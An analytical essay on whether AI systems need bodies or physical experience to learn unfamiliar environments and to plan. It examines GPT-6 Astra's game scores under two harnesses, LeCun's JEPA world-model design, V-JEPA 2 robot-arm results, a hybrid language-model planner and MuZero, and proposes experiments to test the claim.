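When the games came out, the best AI systems scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own system for managing context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher score in its headline claim and calls the test saturated. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

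Astra's results are strong evidence against the claim that a system needs a body to learn how an unfamiliar environment works. Astra learned from the effects of its actions, the way a person turns the knobs on an unfamiliar stove to see which burner lights. It acted through digital tool use, the weakest grade of embodiment.

A kitchen would be harder in ways these games don't test. ARC Prize points out that its environments are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In a real kitchen, a faulty burner might light on the second attempt, and a guest might arrive early and change what counts as a good dinner.

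### Whether memory in the harness belongs to the system

Astra scored 37 points higher with a different harness than with the standard one. A long game can produce more information than a model can use well, so the harness software has to keep some of it, summarise some and remove the rest. With the standard harness, Astra may have worked out some rules and then lost track of them. If so, part of its lower score reflects poor memory rather than an inability to learn.

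A fair comparison gives people and AI the same aids. People use notebooks, so the outside help the other harness gave the model isn't a good reason to count only the lower score, as some people would. The lower score doesn't measure the model alone either. Without a harness, a language model can't press a key or see what happens next, so the standard harness is also an aid, though a more limited one.

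A notebook is a good comparison when the model decides what to write down and when to reread it. If Astra notes that blue squares open doors and looks this up two levels later, it is doing what a person with a notebook would do. The comparison is weaker if the software picks out the important facts and supplies them when they are needed, because a person would have to do that herself. It is weaker still for MAKER, whose software contained the strategy for the one puzzle it had to solve.

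It also matters whether the harness works for other tasks. A person can use the same notebook in a kitchen or a chess club. If a harness helps a model in all kinds of environments, it is reasonable to treat the two as one system and ask how general that system is. If engineers have to rebuild the harness for each kind of task, some of the generality comes from the engineers.

Researchers could measure the harness's contribution by testing several models with several harnesses. If every model improved by about the same amount with OpenAI's context management, the software would account for most of the gain. If only Astra improved, the gain would depend on Astra's ability to use the software. Live Science reports that rival developers can't use this harness, so nobody outside OpenAI can easily run the full comparison. Chen, Wang and Qu consider dividing credit between model and harness one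 of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use the whole product, provided the product includes the same harness. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models, since they can all use the standard harness. Neither score shows whether Astra retains what it learned. To find out, researchers could let it finish a game, start a new session a month later with only its saved notes, and give it a different game with some of the same rules. A person could play the same two games with her own notes for comparison, though she would probably also remember some of the rules.

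## Does planning require a model learned from physical experience?

Having a body and planning ahead are separate features, but according to one argument, planning depends on having a body. To plan, a system has to predict what its actions would lead to, and the argument is that it can learn to do this only from experience of how the physical world responds to action. A language model has learned from text about the world without acting in it, so on this view it can't predict consequences or plan.

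Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of an argument like this. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* quotes him telling an audience in October 2026 that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. He accepted that language models do well at coding and mathematics, but thinks they do so because both fields involve predictable sequences. Most information in the real world, he argues, is much harder to predict.

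It is hard to dispute that planning requires prediction, but there is disagreement about where a system can learn to predict. LeCun's own view is more moderate than the argument above. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he wants machines to learn mostly by watching, because trying things out in the real world is expensive and dangerous. A self-driving car might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends in a skid, whereas a person can foresee the skid from what she already knows about moving objects. He thinks infants also learn much of this by observation, since they intervene very little in their first months.

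### How LeCun's planner works

LeCun's 2022 paper proposes a design and doesn't report on a finished system. The design has a perception module, a world model, a module that scores how bad a state is, and an "actor" that proposes actions. A short-term memory stores states and their scores, and a "configurator" sets up the other modules for the task. To plan, the system does the following:

1. It encodes what its sensors report as a description of the present state.
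2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. It predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. It gives each predicted state a cost and adds up the costs.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to look for a cheaper sequence.
6. It carries out the first action of the cheapest sequence, observes what happens, and plans again.

If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the system takes there, the world model predicts the next state and the planner looks for the actions that make the total cost $F$ as small as possible:

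$$s_{t+1}=\text{Pred}(s_t,a_t)\qquad F=\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(s_t)$$

Suppose a robot is warming a custard from 40°C to a target of 60°C, on a ring with only two settings. Low heat adds 10 degrees in a minute. High heat adds 20 and leaves the ring so hot that the custard gains an extra 10 degrees in the following minute. The error of a state is the number of degrees between the custard and its target.

| Actions | Predicted temperatures | Costs | Total |
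|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 60°C, 90°C | 0 + 30 | 30 |
| High, low | 60°C, 80°C | 0 + 20 | 20 |
| Low, high | 50°C, 70°C | 10 + 10 | 20 |
| Low, low | 50°C, 60°C | 10 + 0 | 10 |

A planner that looked only one minute ahead would choose high, which reaches the target immediately and then overshoots it. The robot looks two minutes ahead, so it chooses low. If the custard is then at 47°C instead of 50°C, perhaps because the pan is heavy, the robot plans again from 47°C, so the method tolerates a somewhat inaccurate world model. But a model that omitted the leftover heat would give "high, low" and "low, low" the same total cost of 10, so the robot might choose high and spoil the custard.

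Engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns its world model and part of its cost. The learned part of the cost, the "critic", estimates costs further ahead. A good critic would have learned that a very hot ring leads to trouble, so even a planner that predicts only one minute ahead would avoid it.

LeCun also includes a faster mode, in which the system acts directly on what it perceives without predicting anything. It can learn these reactions by imitating its own earlier plans, just as a cook who once had to think about turning down the ring now does it automatically. Animal researchers draw a similar distinction between planning and habit.

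### Why JEPA predicts features and not pixels

If a robot has to predict every pixel of its camera's next picture, its model will use much of its computation on unpredictable details. For example, nobody can predict where each bubble in a simmering pot will burst, although it may be easy to predict that the pot will boil over.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns camera images into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene, and predicts how these will change. To train such a model on video, researchers hide parts of a clip. One network, the encoder, computes features of the visible parts, and another uses these to predict the features of the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual features.

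The model could make perfect predictions without learning anything if its encoder produced the same numbers for every scene. V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, avoids this by taking the target features from a copy of the encoder that changes slowly and that training doesn't adjust directly.

Ignoring detail can also remove information the planner needs. If the features leave out the slight change of colour that shows butter is about to burn, the planner can't take it into account. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *V-JEPA 2* that their planner's abilities depend on what the features capture.

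### A robot arm that learned mostly from video

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, is the most direct test of his idea. It first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, which shows events but doesn't record anyone's actions as commands. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the encoder's features would change after a given movement of a robot arm. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video of people steering such an arm, along with the arm's recorded positions. The data didn't include what the person was trying to do or whether it worked.

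They tested the model on arms of the same kind in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The robot received a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new position, and looked for the actions $a_{1:T}$ that minimised

$$\left\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s,z)-z_g\right\rVert_1$$

Here $s$ is the arm's position, $z$ represents the features of the current camera image, $P$ gives the predicted features after the actions, and $z_g$ represents the features of the goal picture. The bars denote the sum of the differences between the two lists of numbers. The planner searched for good actions over ten rounds. It tried 800 random ones in the first round, and in each later round it tried 800 more like those with the best predicted results.

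Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they trained further on data from the same collection. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup it is holding | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box it is holding | 70% | 75% |
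| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Octo had learned from more than a million recorded robot movements, compared with about 23,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC, so more robot data can't explain V-JEPA 2-AC's success. However, 20 attempts is a small number. V-JEPA 2-AC seems to have been better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, even though placing a cup requires grasping it, and that difference could easily be chance.

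The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds on the same graphics processor. In tests at one laboratory, Cosmos never picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. This is good evidence that predicting features instead of video makes planning faster. It is weaker evidence that the predictions are better, because Cosmos was so slow that the researchers let it consider only 80 possible actions per round, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC.

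These results provide only limited evidence about long-range planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners planned only one action ahead, and one action could move the hand by at most about 13 centimetres. To pick up and place an object, the robot also received two intermediate pictures, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination, so people had already worked out the order of the steps. Assran and colleagues explain that planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions manually before finding one that worked.

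LeWorldModel, a successor from 2026, is much smaller, with about 15 million parameters. French Tech Journal reports that it plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pre-trained models, and that its training is simpler and more stable. The outlet considers it an open question whether these advantages will hold for larger models and more complex environments.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop such models. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting from fundamental research and predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to attract investors. AMI wants to build a "universal world model" as a basis for general intelligence, but LeCun gave no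 definite date for a first model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In October 2026 he said the company's models were still in development, so V-JEPA 2 remains better evidence for his approach than anything from AMI.

### Checking a language model's predictions

If language models are bad at predicting consequences, a separate world model might help them. In June 2026, Song and Cai tested this with a hybrid planner in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*. Their tasks had linked parts, such as workflows in which some jobs can't start until others are finished, or machines in which one fault causes another. They trained a small world model, with fewer than 100,000 parameters, on records of what each action did.

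At each step, the small model predicts the result and estimates the risk of every available action. The language model receives a short list of these predictions, chooses an action and predicts what will change. The planner then compares the two models' predictions for that action. If they differ too much, it prompts the language model to reconsider.

In one example, the language model chose to do job 3 and predicted that this would complete both job 3 and job 7. The small model predicted that only job 3 would be complete, because job 7 also depended on job 4, which nobody had done yet. A cook makes the same mistake if she finishes the sauce and ticks off the lasagne, forgetting that she hasn't boiled the pasta. The two models agreed on one of the two predicted changes, so their agreement score was 1/2. The correction fixes the wrong prediction about what an action has achieved before later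 decisions can depend on it.

In Song and Cai's main result, the hybrid completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a language agent that replanned after each step. But most of those runs didn't use a language model. To save money, the researchers used a program that imitated a language agent's choices, mistakes and responses to correction, and they set its error rates using only five runs of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They also tested GPT-4o-mini itself on the same four kinds of task and on a fifth, following links in a database of facts.

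| Test | Measure | Language agent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent | Tasks completed | 66.8% | 83.8% |
| Simulated agent | Wrong predictions | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, same four kinds of task | Tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, same four kinds of task | Wrong predictions | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, database of facts | Tasks completed | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, database of facts | Wrong predictions | 88.8% | 79.7% |

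With the real model, the corrections removed most of the wrong predictions on the first four kinds of task but couldn't raise the success rate, which was already 100%. Elsewhere the paper reports success rates of 75.5% and 79.5% for live runs on one of those four, which is hard to reconcile with 100%. The 17-point gain in the simulation also depends on the simulation's assumptions about how the agent responds to correction. The gain hardly depended on the small model's accuracy. The hybrid succeeded 77.7% of the time with a small model that predicted transitions with 70% accuracy, and 76.9% of the time with one that was 99.5% accurate.

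On the database tasks, the language agent was wrong about 89% of the states it predicted, yet it completed 83% of the tasks. It saw the real state after every action, so a wrong prediction did little harm unless it led to a bad choice. An agent that can easily check its surroundings may need much less foresight than LeCun's argument suggests.

The study supports his view that explicit predictions can make an agent more reliable. But the small model learned entirely from computer records, so the study doesn't support the idea that the predictions must come from physical experience.

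### Planning without physical experience

MuZero is the clearest counterexample to the claim that planning requires a model learned from physical experience. This program, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and reached the level of the best programs of its time. Its developers gave it the legal moves in the current position but not the rules for what would happen after a move, so it had to learn a model of that.

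MuZero encodes a board position as a list of numbers. For each possible move it evaluates, its model predicts the list for the resulting position, the promising moves from there, and the likely winner. MuZero uses these predictions to search through many possible continuations before it moves. The lists keep information that helps predict what matters for playing well. Like a JEPA model, MuZero isn't trained to reproduce its input.

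Planning requires a model of what actions do, but a system doesn't have to learn that model from physical experience, and may not have to learn it at all. MuZero, which plans by any reasonable definition, learned its model of chess from the consequences of its own moves over a huge number of games, all played inside a computer. Conventional planners that solve block puzzles don't need even simulated experience, because people write down the preconditions and effects of every action for them.

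Language-model agents are a less clear-cut case. The best ones can complete many software tasks that take a skilled person hours. They also get plenty of feedback on their actions, such as whether a program crashes or whether proof-checking software accepts a step in a proof. The models get such feedback during reinforcement learning too, so they have learned from more than text. But an agent could finish a long software task with very little planning, by repeatedly making a change, running the tests and undoing the change if they fail.

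Puzzles solved without tools are better evidence because the model can't try anything out. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the planning problems with random names, it had to keep track of what each action would change without seeing any results. It may have relied on simple methods that avoid a long search, but even these require it to predict the consequences of its actions correctly. LeCun could accept this, since he already grants that language models do well where sequences are predictable, but then his claim would no longer be about planning in general.

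### Limiting the claim to physical tasks

The narrower claim is that a system must learn from physical data to plan well in physical settings, where quantities vary continuously and the results of actions are uncertain. This claim is much more plausible. A cook can't undo a burnt sauce, so each failed attempt means starting again, and she can't learn from a recipe how quickly her pan will heat on her stove.

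Planning with continuous quantities doesn't always require a model learned from physical experience. Engineers have used predictive models to control machines since the 1950s, as LeCun points out, and they can often write these models as equations. A spacecraft's computer can plan a change of course without having learned anything from earlier flights. Uncertain results don't always require a learned model either, because a planner that checks the situation after every action can correct for moderate errors, as the robot did with the custard.

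The claim is strongest for things that are hard to describe with accurate equations, such as dough, cloth or a slippery box. Some results fit it. In Butter-Bench, language models steering a small robot had particular trouble planning movements through space. Without earlier training on robot data, the standard vision-language model that Physical Intelligence tested also failed at every household task. But the Butter-Bench models are from 2025, and the failure at one of the household tasks, spreading peanut butter, may have more to do with controlling a knife than with planning.

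A robot may succeed at housework without much planning, so its success doesn't show whether planning requires a model learned from physical experience. A vision-language-action model can turn camera images directly into movements, which is closer to LeCun's fast mode than to planning. If it folds a towel well, that may show only that folding towels takes little planning after enough practice.

V-JEPA 2 shows that physical data can be enough for planning over short distances, but it does not show that such data is necessary. It also counts against the strictest version of the claim, that a planner must learn from its own body. The model was trained mostly on videos of other people and things, and otherwise on data from similar robot arms in other laboratories. A defender of the claim can still argue that a planner needs recordings of physical events, even if it took no part in them.

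### What would refute the narrower claim

To refute the narrower claim, researchers would need a model trained only on text and code, with no robot data. They could connect it to a robot arm, give it the sensor readings as numbers, and set it tasks, without practice, using unfamiliar objects that vary in weight and in how easy they are to grip. Mistakes should be impossible to undo, and the action that looks best at first should sometimes ruin the result, as high heat does with the custard. If the model did about as well as a planner that had learned from physical data and used the same arm and sensors, the claim would be false for those tasks.

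The researchers would also have to check that the system succeeded because it planned. They could run the same system without letting it compare predicted outcomes before acting. If it did just as well, the tasks didn't require planning, and the result wouldn't be evidence for or against the claim.

A strong language model might pass by writing its own simulator from textbook physics and planning with it. This should count as a refutation, because the model would have had no physical experience. The objection that the people who wrote the textbooks had measured real objects supports only the weaker claim that *somebody* must have had physical experience.

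If the model failed, the claim would still be unproven, because the sensor readings might leave out something important or the next model might succeed. A more informative experiment would train two copies of the same model further, one on recordings of physical events and the other on an equal amount of text and code about similar events. Both would then plan the same tasks with the same arm. If the copy trained on recordings was much better at avoiding irreversible mistakes, and more text didn't close the gap, that would be good reason to think that descriptions leave out something a physical planner needs.
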